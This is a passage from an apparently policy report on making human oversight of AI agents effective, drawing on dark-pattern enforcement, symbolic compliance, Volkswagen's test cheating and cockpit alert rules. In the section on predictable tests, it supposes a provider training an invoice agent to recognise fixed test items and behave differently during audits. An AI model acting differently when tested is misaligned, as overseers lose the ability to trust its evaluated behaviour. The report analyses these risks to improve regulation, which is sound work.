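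Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, consisting of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million customers were affected, so the refunds average about $43 each, and the settlement caps them at $51. The total is large for a consumer case, but it equals roughly five weeks of Prime subscription fees, which were $25 billion a year according to the complaint. The FTC traced the conduct back to 2014. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing beyond what the court had already decided, and a spokesman told Smith (2025), a reporter at Fortune, that the company and its executives had "always followed the law".

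Much of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025) repeats ROSCA in slightly different words. But one part reads like a designer's instructions. Amazon must:

- offer a clear option or button for declining, and may not label it along the lines of "no thanks, I don't want free shipping";
- mention Prime membership on the button that starts it, for example with "Join Prime";
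- remove a "double-stacked" sign-up button;
- show the price on the sign-up page and state there that the subscription renews.

The law firm Proskauer rightly calls this "prescriptive design", because a ban that names no design led to a ten-year design rule for one company. However, the order doesn't limit how many clicks cancelling may take. Cancelling must not be "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming", and the parties could argue again about what that means.

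The prescribed sign-up page is close to one Amazon introduced in September 2020 and then withdrew. It had a "No thanks" button, a visible price and a sign-up button that mentioned Prime or a free trial. The FTC could ask for specific features with some confidence because Amazon had tried them on real customers. Regulators of AI agents seldom have comparable evidence. Anthropic's test of a dangerous command, for example, measured how badly one kind of prompt worked but didn't identify a better one.

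Two other terms of the order would suit a rule about agents. If the FTC adopts a new general rule on subscriptions, that rule replaces the order's design instructions, so the order can't hold Amazon to an outdated screen. Amazon must also keep a copy of every version of its sign-up and cancellation pages, including text that appears only when the cursor passes over it, so investigators won't have to reconstruct what customers saw.

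The FTC had used the general ban against Epic Games a few years earlier. It alleged that confusing and inconsistent buttons in *Fortnite* made players buy things by accident, such as when they were waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges, and it locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. In a settlement announced in December 2022, Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds and to stop charging players without their express consent. This order prescribes much less of the screen than Amazon's does. A single button press was enough to charge players, so a required confirmation step could plausibly have prevented many of the purchases.

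### The rule that would have applied to everyone

In October 2024, while the Amazon case was under way, the FTC also finalised a specific rule, known as "click-to-cancel", which would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. An inspector could have compared Amazon's six clicks to cancel with its one or two to sign up, without commissioning a survey. The rule would also have covered gyms, newspapers and software companies.

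A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, just before its main provisions were to take effect, in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. The court ruled on procedural grounds because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law required, as Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains. The decision isn't evidence that writing a specific rule was a bad idea, but it shows that one missed step can undo years of work.

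In February 2026 the FTC formally restored its older rule from 1973, which covers only plans that send customers a product every month unless they refuse it. In March it restarted the rulemaking with a call for comments. According to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), the FTC offered no draft text and asked whether a new rule was needed or whether education and enforcement of existing law would be enough.

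Cities and states can act on their own. New York City announced a click-to-cancel rule in July 2026, due to take effect on 1 October. Campbell (2026), in *Mamdani announces new Click-to-Cancel rule for New York City*, describes it as a revival of the FTC's idea.

### Europe's ban and its proposed successor

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Online platforms are services that publish material supplied by their users, such as social networks and marketplaces. The article also excludes practices already covered by EU consumer law on unfair commercial practices or by the GDPR. Most subscription traps and cookie banners therefore fall outside it, as would the approval screen of the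 wholesaler's invoice agent.

Enforcement has been modest. In December 2025, after a two-year investigation, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches, its first fine under the Act. One breach was the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark. Users had long taken it as a sign of a verified identity, but X sold it without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their forms for reporting illegal content.

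The checkmark case is relevant to agents, even though the wholesaler's software isn't an online platform. An approval prompt that labels a payee "verified" when nobody has checked the bank account would mislead the clerk in much the same way, just as the clerk is deciding whether to approve the payment.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a much wider ban in the Digital Fairness Act. Article 10 of the proposal would bar traders from running online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that this borrows wording from Article 25 but applies to every trader with an online interface, which closes the gap. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in cases that affect much of the EU.

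The proposal adds a blacklist of designs that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority wouldn't have to prove that a listed design deceived anyone. The Commission could extend the list without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and want it to cover the whole list of unfair practices, not only the digital ones. Another article prohibits designing an interface to undermine the Act's new digital obligations.

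A blacklist specifies which designs firms may not use. Checking for a banned design is nearly as easy as checking for a required button, but firms can still use any design that isn't on the list, including ones invented later. A blacklist is therefore less likely than a required design to keep a poor interface in use. It will always lag behind firms that invent new tricks, so the proposal keeps the general ban as well.

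The Act is only a proposal, and neither Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position. It would apply twelve months after entering into force. It also covers AI agents that act for consumers, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect people well when they use such agents. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups that has pressed for stronger rules.

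### Counting steps in California

California's privacy law also contains a general ban, under which agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. The state's regulations add a standard called "symmetry in choice", which requires the path to the more private option to be no longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the path to the less private one. For example, a banner with "Accept all" and "More information" fails because refusing takes an extra step.

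In March 2025 the state's privacy agency applied this standard to Honda. Visitors to Honda's website who wanted to turn off advertising cookies had to move a switch and then confirm their choice, while turning the cookies back on took a single click on "Allow All". The agency could prove the difference by counting the steps, without a survey or internal emails. Honda agreed to pay $632,500, change its process and consult a specialist in interface design. The fine also covered other violations, such as demanding more personal information than Honda needed to handle a privacy request.

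The deceptive designs that are easiest to prove aren't always the most harmful. One extra click probably deterred far fewer people than Amazon's pages of warnings and offers, and colour or wording can steer people even when each choice takes the same number of clicks, as the French authority found with cookie banners. But the symmetry standard is a clever compromise because it doesn't fix the number or appearance of the buttons, and it would work just as well for a voice assistant, where an inspector could count the questions.

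The standard also forbids only interfaces that make the protective option harder to choose than the alternative, which would be useful for agents. It would rule out a screen where approving a payment takes one click and refusing it takes three, but would still allow a cautious provider to make approval slower. Legislators would have to decide which option is protective, though. Refusing a payment to an unfamiliar account is usually the protective choice, but stopping an agent that reorders a patient's medicine could do more harm than letting it continue.

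### Evidence, time and imitators

The two American cases with the clearest records differ mainly in how much the authority had to prove about people's states of mind. California's agency issued the Honda order about twenty months after announcing a review of carmakers' privacy practices in July 2023. The FTC took four and a half years to get from its first formal demand for information to the Amazon settlement, and Iliad was in use for about seven years. Consumer groups, including EPIC, a privacy organisation unrelated to the games company, had publicly described the same practices even before the FTC's demand, as EPIC's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* (2025) notes.

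Amazon shortened its cancellation process during those years, in March 2023, three months before the FTC sued. The court's order attributes the change to government regulators. So an investigation can improve an interface long before any judgment, at least when the company knows it is being investigated.

It is harder to tell whether companies outside the investigation improve theirs. In early 2024, more than a year after the Epic settlement and several months after the FTC had sued Amazon, consumer authorities from 26 countries checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. They found at least one possible dark pattern on about three-quarters of them. The review can't show whether the share had been falling, and many of the sites lay beyond the FTC's reach, but it suggests that the two cases hadn't rid the market of dark patterns. The US government also sued the software company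 Adobe over its subscriptions in 2024. Other companies may be more careful after Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement, but a settlement doesn't give them a definition of "simple".

### An honest prompt that nobody reads

Bans on deceptive interfaces would be useful against some AI agents. Suppose a shopping agent shows a bright button marked "Get it today" and a faint link marked "No, I'd rather pay more later", and the button also starts a subscription. The FTC could challenge that under the laws it used against Amazon, even though an AI system chose the product. It could use the same laws against an agent that hides its commission, asks again after every refusal, or calls a purchase free when it isn't.

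A ban on deceptive interfaces would not have covered the prompts in Anthropic's study, where testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Those prompts displayed the command openly and were not designed to extract a "yes". They contained no false statement or hidden option, and refusing took no more steps than approving. The ban would not cover the wholesaler's prompts either, where the clerk approves a false invoice as the 212th prompt of the month.

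The proposed Digital Fairness Act would be hard to apply to the clerk's case, because it protects consumers and the clerk is an employee using software that a business bought. A lawyer could argue that an endless series of prompts distorts people's behaviour, which the Act covers even without deception. But an authority would then have to explain which interface would have distorted the clerk's behaviour less, and so would again have to specify a design or a result.

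Regulators could more easily act against false advertising. If the provider of the invoice agent promises that "human approval protects you from fraud", but its own tests show that clerks approve most false invoices, the promise is misleading. However, the provider could fix this by deleting the promise, without changing the approval prompt.

That example depends on the provider having run the tests. The case against Amazon was strong because the company had studied its customers carefully and written down what it found. According to the complaint, when a manager raised concerns about Prime in an email to a large group, a vice president replied that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email". A company that never measures whether people read its prompts leaves much less for investigators to find. Planted tests are the most direct way to learn whether oversight of AI agents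 works, but a provider worried about lawsuits might prefer not to run them.

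## How do firms comply on paper with each kind of rule?

Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible form that a rule requires without providing the protection that lawmakers wanted. It can happen under all four types of rule, often without anyone lying. For example, a provider that never tests whether people read its prompts can still show a regulator a written oversight policy, training certificates and a log with a name beside every approval.

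### How paperwork becomes proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, gave the best-known account of symbolic compliance, most fully in her book *Working Law* (2016). She studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not specify clearly what employers had to do to comply. Lawyers and personnel managers introduced anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. Some of these helped employees and others did very little, but they became so common that judges started to treat their existence as a sign of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

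Edelman and colleagues tested this idea on a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures. Employers had, in effect, helped to shape the law that governed them. This can happen without anyone being cynical. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in the complaint procedure, and a busy judge can read a written policy much faster than they can investigate a workplace.

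Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to privacy, notably in *Industry Unbound* (2021). Privacy laws contain vague duties, such as building data protection into a product's design. Companies responded by appointing privacy officers, conducting impact assessments and buying compliance software, while the engineers who designed the products often had little to do with any of it. Waldman relied heavily on interviews, which show how this happens better than they show how common it is.

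The AI Act's duty to assign competent, trained overseers could go the same way. Suppose the wholesaler's manager takes a forty-minute online course before supervising the hiring agent, and the firm files the certificate. If the authorities accept the certificate as proof of competence, other firms will buy the same course, and within a few years an overseer may count as competent just for having taken it.

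### Banks and the overdraft default

Vague duties are the easiest to satisfy only on paper, but firms can do the same with exact ones. American banks can charge a fee when they let customers spend more than their accounts hold. Since 2010, federal rules have barred this fee on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases unless the customer has actively agreed to the service. Expecting banks to resist, regulators also required a separate notice about the fees, equal account terms for customers who decline, and a written confirmation for those who accept.

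Banks had a great deal to lose from the rule, because the fees it covered brought in an estimated $20 billion in 2009, according to *When Nudges Fail* (Willis 2013). In an earlier study of banks, the median fee was $27 and the median debit card overdraft was about $20. For a customer who repaid the overdraft after a week, that fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. The 14% of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90% of all overdraft fees.

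Banks mostly followed the letter of the rules but made the protective option tiresome. They wrote to customers, phoned frequent overdrafters at home and stationed staff beside cash machines. New customers had to tick "yes" or "no" when they opened an account, which the regulators allowed, and some banks blocked existing customers from online banking until they had chosen too. A default has little effect when people are forced to choose. One bank's advertisement read "Don't lose your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection", which implied that the new rule would take away something valuable.

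By the end of 2010, 45% of frequent overdrafters at a group of large banks had agreed to the fees, and 66% had at the banks with the highest rates. Community banks that offered the service reported a 60% agreement rate across all their accounts. In one survey, almost half of those who had agreed said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing, and 60% wanted to avoid a charge for declined card purchases, though no such charge existed. In 2012, more than half of the people who had paid a covered fee in the past year didn't believe they had agreed to the service.

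These facts came from surveys, bank advertisements and account data that a federal agency collected. An inspector who checked only whether each bank used the required notice would have found little wrong.

Willis concluded that the default had largely failed the people it was designed for. Sarin (2019), in *Making Consumer Finance Work*, used data from every bank and zip code in the United States and found that the overdraft reform had made consumers better off, contrary to earlier legal scholarship. They could both be partly right. If 45% of frequent overdrafters agreed to the fees, banks could no longer charge the other 55% for these overdrafts. Willis cites an estimate that total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, to $31.6 billion in 2011, but even that drop could have saved customers as much as $5 billion a year.

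A rule that agents must ask before spending money, unless the user has switched the prompts off, would invite similar tactics. A provider could offer to switch them off every morning, in the name of "keep your agent running smoothly", until the user accepts. Users might need little persuasion, since about half of Claude Code's command-line users had already written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt.

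### Browser choice screens

Choice screens are another design rule that depends on the cooperation of a company that wants a different result. In 2009 Microsoft settled a European competition case by promising to show Windows users a screen offering rival browsers alongside its own Internet Explorer. The screen appeared in March 2010, and by that November people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it, according to the European Commission.

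Then an update to Windows 7 left out the screen, and from May 2011 until July 2012 about 15 million users who should have seen it did not. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. The rule was about as easy to inspect as a design rule can be, since anyone with a new European computer could have checked whether the screen appeared, but someone still had to check, and the Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance.

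The EU's Digital Markets Act brought choice screens to phones in March 2024. Apple had good reason to keep people on its browser, Safari, because Google paid it about $20 billion in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine, according to evidence in an American court case. Apple's first screen appeared when a user opened Safari, and it listed the alternatives with little information about them. Rival browser makers complained, and within weeks the Commission opened an investigation into whether the design stopped people from really choosing. Apple changed the screen, and the Commission closed the case in 2025 without finding a violation.

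Even the imperfect screen seems to have had some effect. Mozilla reported that daily users of its Firefox browser on iPhones roughly doubled in Germany and France in about a year. Mozilla has an interest in praising choice screens, and Firefox started from a small share, so the figures don't show that the market changed much. But they suggest that a reluctant company can't always make a required screen useless.

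### Volkswagen and the predictable test

If firms can defeat a required screen, regulators can require a result instead. Under American limits on diesel emissions, carmakers could choose any engine technology as long as the exhaust stayed below a limit in a laboratory test. But making an engine cleaner can reduce its power and fuel economy, which car buyers notice, while they can't see nitrogen oxides.

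Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect laboratory test equipment and run cleanly while connected to it. On the road, their emissions were more than 40 times the permitted level. The deception lasted nearly seven years and cost the company $14.7 billion in one American judgment alone, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. A small non-profit group, rather than the regulators, discovered it by paying a university researcher to drive two Volkswagens on ordinary roads and measure the exhaust.

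The regulators had seen a very similar case in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a test at more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. Their engines passed, but after some time on the open road the software switched to a setting that saved fuel and polluted more. Coglianese and Nash put the excess at over a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers disputed that they had cheated and settled in 1998 for $83 million.

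Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that an outcome rule is only as good as the regulator's ability to monitor outcomes. Volkswagen's engineers knew what the test would look like, and their software detected when it was happening. The freedom to choose the technology, which is the main attraction of an outcome rule, also let them build an engine that behaved differently during the test.

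A firm can also pass a test legally with a product that causes harm the test doesn't measure. American airbags originally had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man. They did, but they also killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Medicine bottles had to be child-resistant, and manufacturers made them so hard to open that some adults left the caps off. In both cases, as The Regulatory Review explains, regulators later added what the first test had left out.

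The sample outcome rule for the invoice agent has the same weaknesses. If the official test always used the same twenty false invoices, a provider could train its agent to recognise them. A less honest provider could make the prompt flash red whenever it detected one. The clerk would then pass the test and go back to approving everything. The requirement to limit false alarms addresses the medicine bottle problem, but it doesn't help if the provider knows which invoices are in the test.

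### New Zealand's leaking buildings

In New Zealand, some building methods were hardly tested, so nobody needed to cheat on a test. The country replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the aim was to make building more innovative and efficient. Builders could use any method that met the code's broad objectives.

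Builders adopted cheaper methods, including new kinds of outer wall panel and synthetic stucco, and many of the resulting homes let in water. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, gives several reasons why nobody stopped them. The code included too little about keeping moisture out, and the law didn't require inspections during construction. Developers could have a building certified by the local authority or by a private certifier of their choice, and the authority had to accept the private certificate. Neither the authorities nor the private certifiers knew how to judge the new walls. Local authorities that wanted development were also reluctant to be strict, because developers could choose where to build. May calls the result a race to the bottom.

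The symptoms appeared from the mid-1990s, but the scandal broke only in 2002, when the *New Zealand Herald* began a series of about two dozen articles. Early reports put the number of affected homes at up to 18,000. Later estimates of affected buildings reached nearly 90,000. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the liability.

Some builders and certifiers probably believed that the walls would keep the rain out, so not all of this was gaming. But a certifier who depends on developers for work has little reason to ask awkward questions, and the future owner, who would pay for the damage, often wasn't there to ask them. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also points to weak feedback from local authorities and confusion over who was responsible for spotting failures, so early leaks didn't lead to a better code.

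The official inquiries didn't recommend a return to detailed prescription. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the system that replaced the failed one in 2004 was still performance-based but more conservative. New Zealand's experience is therefore weak evidence against outcome rules in general, but better evidence against combining a vague outcome with a certifier chosen by the builder. A law that required "effective" oversight of AI agents and let each provider choose its own assessor would have the same two features.

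### New York's missing audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The law is a management rule, because it requires a check but no particular result.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate is 80% of the men's, an "impact ratio" of 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't violate Local Law 144, but American authorities generally treat it as evidence of possible discrimination under other laws. An employer with a bad result must therefore publish evidence that could help someone sue it. It may prefer to risk the fines for not publishing, which are $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation.

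*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in late 2023, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required audits and notices, searching as a job seeker would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

These numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. An employer that published no audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't check whether the law required an audit. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. But in a companion study, several auditing firms said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them.

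Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Some audits used invented test data instead of data from real applicants, and at least one of these used randomly generated scores. Random scores make almost any tool look fair because they don't depend on the tool.

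Missing data was much more common. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the calculation leaves those people out. Suppose the tool in the example above also rejected 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 40 of 150 women, and its impact ratio was about 0.53, not 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could lie below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share was 28%.

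The city's consumer and worker protection department noticed very little of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the department's enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same material. The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had received very few complaints, which isn't surprising, since a rejected applicant is unlikely to know that an audit should exist.

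Still, the law changed some employers' behaviour despite almost no enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported a similar retreat. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because human recruiters can also be biased and nobody has to audit them.

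Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's approach but requires notices and no audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that courts there may still consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, but Edelman's theory predicts trouble here, because a court that doesn't look closely could accept an audit full of random numbers as a sign of good faith.

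### A human in name only

Employers can also avoid New York's law by describing their staff's role differently. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by people or other means. If two employers bought identical software, the one that said its recruiters' judgment counted for at least as much as the tool's output would need no audit. Nobody knows how many of the 23 employers that considered themselves exempt did so for this reason. Some employers posted statements that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough for an exemption.

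The EU's GDPR creates a similar incentive. It restricts decisions with serious effects on people if they are "based solely on automated processing", so a firm can try to avoid the restriction by having an employee confirm each decision. If the wholesaler's manager spent five minutes on each of 400 applications, the review would take more than 33 hours. At five seconds each, it would take about 33 minutes. In both cases, the firm would have 400 approvals in the manager's name.

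Courts can detect this, but sometimes only on appeal. Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal sued the company in Amsterdam after it blocked their accounts over suspected fraud. In 2021 a district court accepted that Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved in the decisions. It treated the existence of a review team as evidence of review, much as American judges had accepted complaint procedures. In 2023 the appeal court disagreed in several of the cases and described the human role as not much more than a symbolic act, because Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or did.

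California's definition of human involvement would exclude a manager who only pretends to review, but not one who tries to review and fails. The testers in Anthropic's study could refuse commands but still approved most of the dangerous ones.

### Where gaming is most likely

Coglianese concedes that firms can game any type of rule, though he suspects that outcome rules make some kinds of gaming more likely. The type of rule seems to matter less than how much a firm gains by defeating it. Willis compares the overdraft default with the policy that inspired it, in which employers enrol new staff in a retirement plan unless they decline. In one study of that policy, over 85% of new employees took part, nearly double the earlier rate. Both policies relied on people's tendency to leave things as they are. Employers and pension providers generally benefit when more people save, but banks lose money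 when customers keep the overdraft default.

Firms don't always game a rule when doing so would be profitable. Willis notes that some banks didn't try very hard to earn overdraft revenue after 2010. A firm also needs a way to satisfy the regulator while defeating the rule's purpose, and a predictable test offers one. Volkswagen's software would have been useless if officials had regularly measured exhaust from randomly chosen cars on the road. But New Zealand's builders defeated their rule's purpose without a predictable test, so avoiding such tests doesn't prevent gaming if nobody checks the result at all.

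The third warning sign is a regulator that sees only documents. In these cases, the most revealing evidence came from people who looked at something other than the firms' own paperwork: a researcher who measured a moving car's exhaust, students who searched careers pages, and auditors who called a hotline. These cases can't show how often firms game rules, though, because rules that firms obey rarely lead to scandals or law review articles.

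All three conditions could easily apply to the wholesaler's hiring agent. The firm would save money by skimping on review, the provider would know the format of any standard audit, and an authority would probably see a PDF. The wholesaler has its own reasons to want careful oversight of the invoice agent, but the provider may win customers by promising few interruptions and, unless it is liable, loses nothing when a false invoice gets through. An authority that asked only the provider for evidence of good oversight would be asking the party with the least to lose from poor oversight.

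## Where has prescribing the interface or its functions worked?

Airline pilots spend much of a flight supervising automation, and American law specifies the colours of their alerts. Other rules prescribe how a self-driving car hands control back to its driver, how quickly a trading firm learns that its software has gone wrong, and what a bank's privacy notice looks like. These are the best examples for advocates of design rules for AI agents, because the regulators often knew a good deal about the interface's users, but some of the rules still failed.

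### Cockpit alerts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, and one of its rules covers alerts to the crew. FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) ranks them by urgency:

| Alert | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately, respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond later | Any except red or green |

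Warnings and cautions on the flight deck must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. The rule also limits the use of red, amber and yellow there for anything other than alerts, so that a red light keeps its meaning.

Much of the rest of the rule restricts alerts. Manufacturers must prevent unnecessary alerts and minimise the effects of false ones. If a faulty alert interferes with flying, the crew must be able to silence it, but not so easily that a pilot might do it by accident or out of habit. The cockpit must then show clearly that the alert is off. When FAA officials proposed these changes in 2009, they said that events the crew doesn't need to know about should not trigger an alert. By that standard, an AI agent's interface would be defective if it showed an approval prompt for every routine invoice.

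A second rule, from 2013, covers the controls and displays as a whole and does not mention colours. eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires the manufacturer to show that trained crews can safely perform all of the equipment's intended tasks. Information must suit the urgency and frequency of each task. The equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage their mistakes.

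The FAA's requirement is nearly as general as the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, but the FAA examines the manufacturer's evidence before the aircraft carries passengers. According to Department of Transportation guidance (2013), manufacturers may evaluate alerts in a laboratory, a simulator or a test flight, though they typically show compliance by describing each light.

It is hard to say how many crashes the alert rule has prevented. AviationPros' *Citing Safety Concerns, Whistleblowers Urge Revamp of Aging Boeing 737 Max Cockpit* describes a 2019 NASA report that examined 18 accidents in which pilots of older aircraft lost control and found a failure of pilot alerting in every one. But a sample of accidents leaves out the flights on which equally poor alerts did no harm.

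### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, updated a 1967 aircraft. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from that sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on two aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people.

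The bad readings also set off other alerts. The captain's control column shook loudly to warn of a stall, and messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US accident investigator, found that Boeing had never tested MCAS together with these alerts. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail surface as MCAS would but did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test pilots did not get the other alerts. Boeing assumed that crews would recognise the problem and respond correctly.

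The aircraft had a stop control, a pair of switches that cut off the automatic movement. On the flight before the first crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. The next crew did not use them, and struggled for several minutes as the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times. A law requiring a stop control would have made no difference, because the aircraft already had one and the pilots had to recognise, amid several alerts, that they needed to use it.

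The MAX didn't fully comply with the alert rule. A manufacturer that updates an old aircraft may ask to follow an older standard if the new one is impractical. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes a 2012 presentation in which Boeing acknowledged that the existing alerts would not comply. Boeing proposed to argue that the cost of complying was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and to ask its finance staff "how to structure our cost story". The FAA granted the exception.

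Boeing also wanted to spare its customers the cost of training pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, and a modern alerting system would have made that requirement more likely. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, while the FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would take four. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

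MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, reviewed the exception for the FAA and called it "a critical link" in the events that led to the crashes, according to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022). MITRE reasoned that new alerts would have required simulator training anyway, which would have removed Boeing's motive for playing down MCAS. Engineers might then have noticed, it argued, that MCAS relied on one sensor. This argument is plausible, but nobody can check several of its steps. Compliance also would not have guaranteed that pilots responded well. In 2009 an Air France Airbus with a modern central display crashed after a series of failure messages. According to French investigators, the messages didn't help the crew identify the problem.

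Boeing estimated that complying would cost more than $10 billion, which MITRE noted could pay for an entirely new aircraft. MITRE concluded that the FAA had no effective way to evaluate the estimate, which weakens Boeing's argument about cost. A provider of AI agents could make a similar claim about a required control, and a regulator would find it at least as hard to check.

In 2020 Congress set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern alerting system. Two versions of the Boeing 737 MAX were going to miss it. Some aviation unions warned that jobs were at risk, while families of people killed in MAX crashes opposed an extension (Claims Journal, 2022). Congress then exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In return, U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires two improvements on every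 MAX, at Boeing's expense: a better system for measuring the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

The deadlines for these improvements began to run only when the FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. New aircraft must have them from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, eleven years after the first crash (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

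The improvements look sensible. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), software now checks the sensors in five ways, blocks or replaces faulty data and shows the pilots which sensor has failed. Canada's regulator had demanded the switch that silences the shaking column. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the new checks would have caught every past failure of these sensors. This test can't show how the checks will handle new kinds of failure, but it is much better evidence than Boeing had for its original assumptions about pilots.

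### Cars that need a driver

UNECE, the UN body that coordinates vehicle standards, regulates systems that drive a car along a motorway while the person behind the wheel does something else. Its *UN Regulation No. 157* on automated lane keeping prescribes in detail how the car hands control back to the driver. The car must monitor whether the driver is in the seat, wearing a belt and alert, judging alertness by signs such as blinking and head movements. When it needs the driver to take over, it must show a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and intensify the request within four seconds. To prevent misunderstanding and misuse, it must also switch off any film the driver is watching on the car's own screen when it makes the request.

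If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally after at least ten seconds. The regulation prescribes what happens when the human fails to act, which few rules on AI oversight do. An equivalent rule for the invoice agent would keep the payment on hold if nobody answers a prompt about a changed bank account. There is little evidence that the regulation reduces crashes, however, because manufacturers have sold few cars with such systems.

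Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated 956 crashes, but in more than half of them it lacked data, Autopilot was not in use, someone else was at fault or the crash wasn't relevant. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, acknowledging that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

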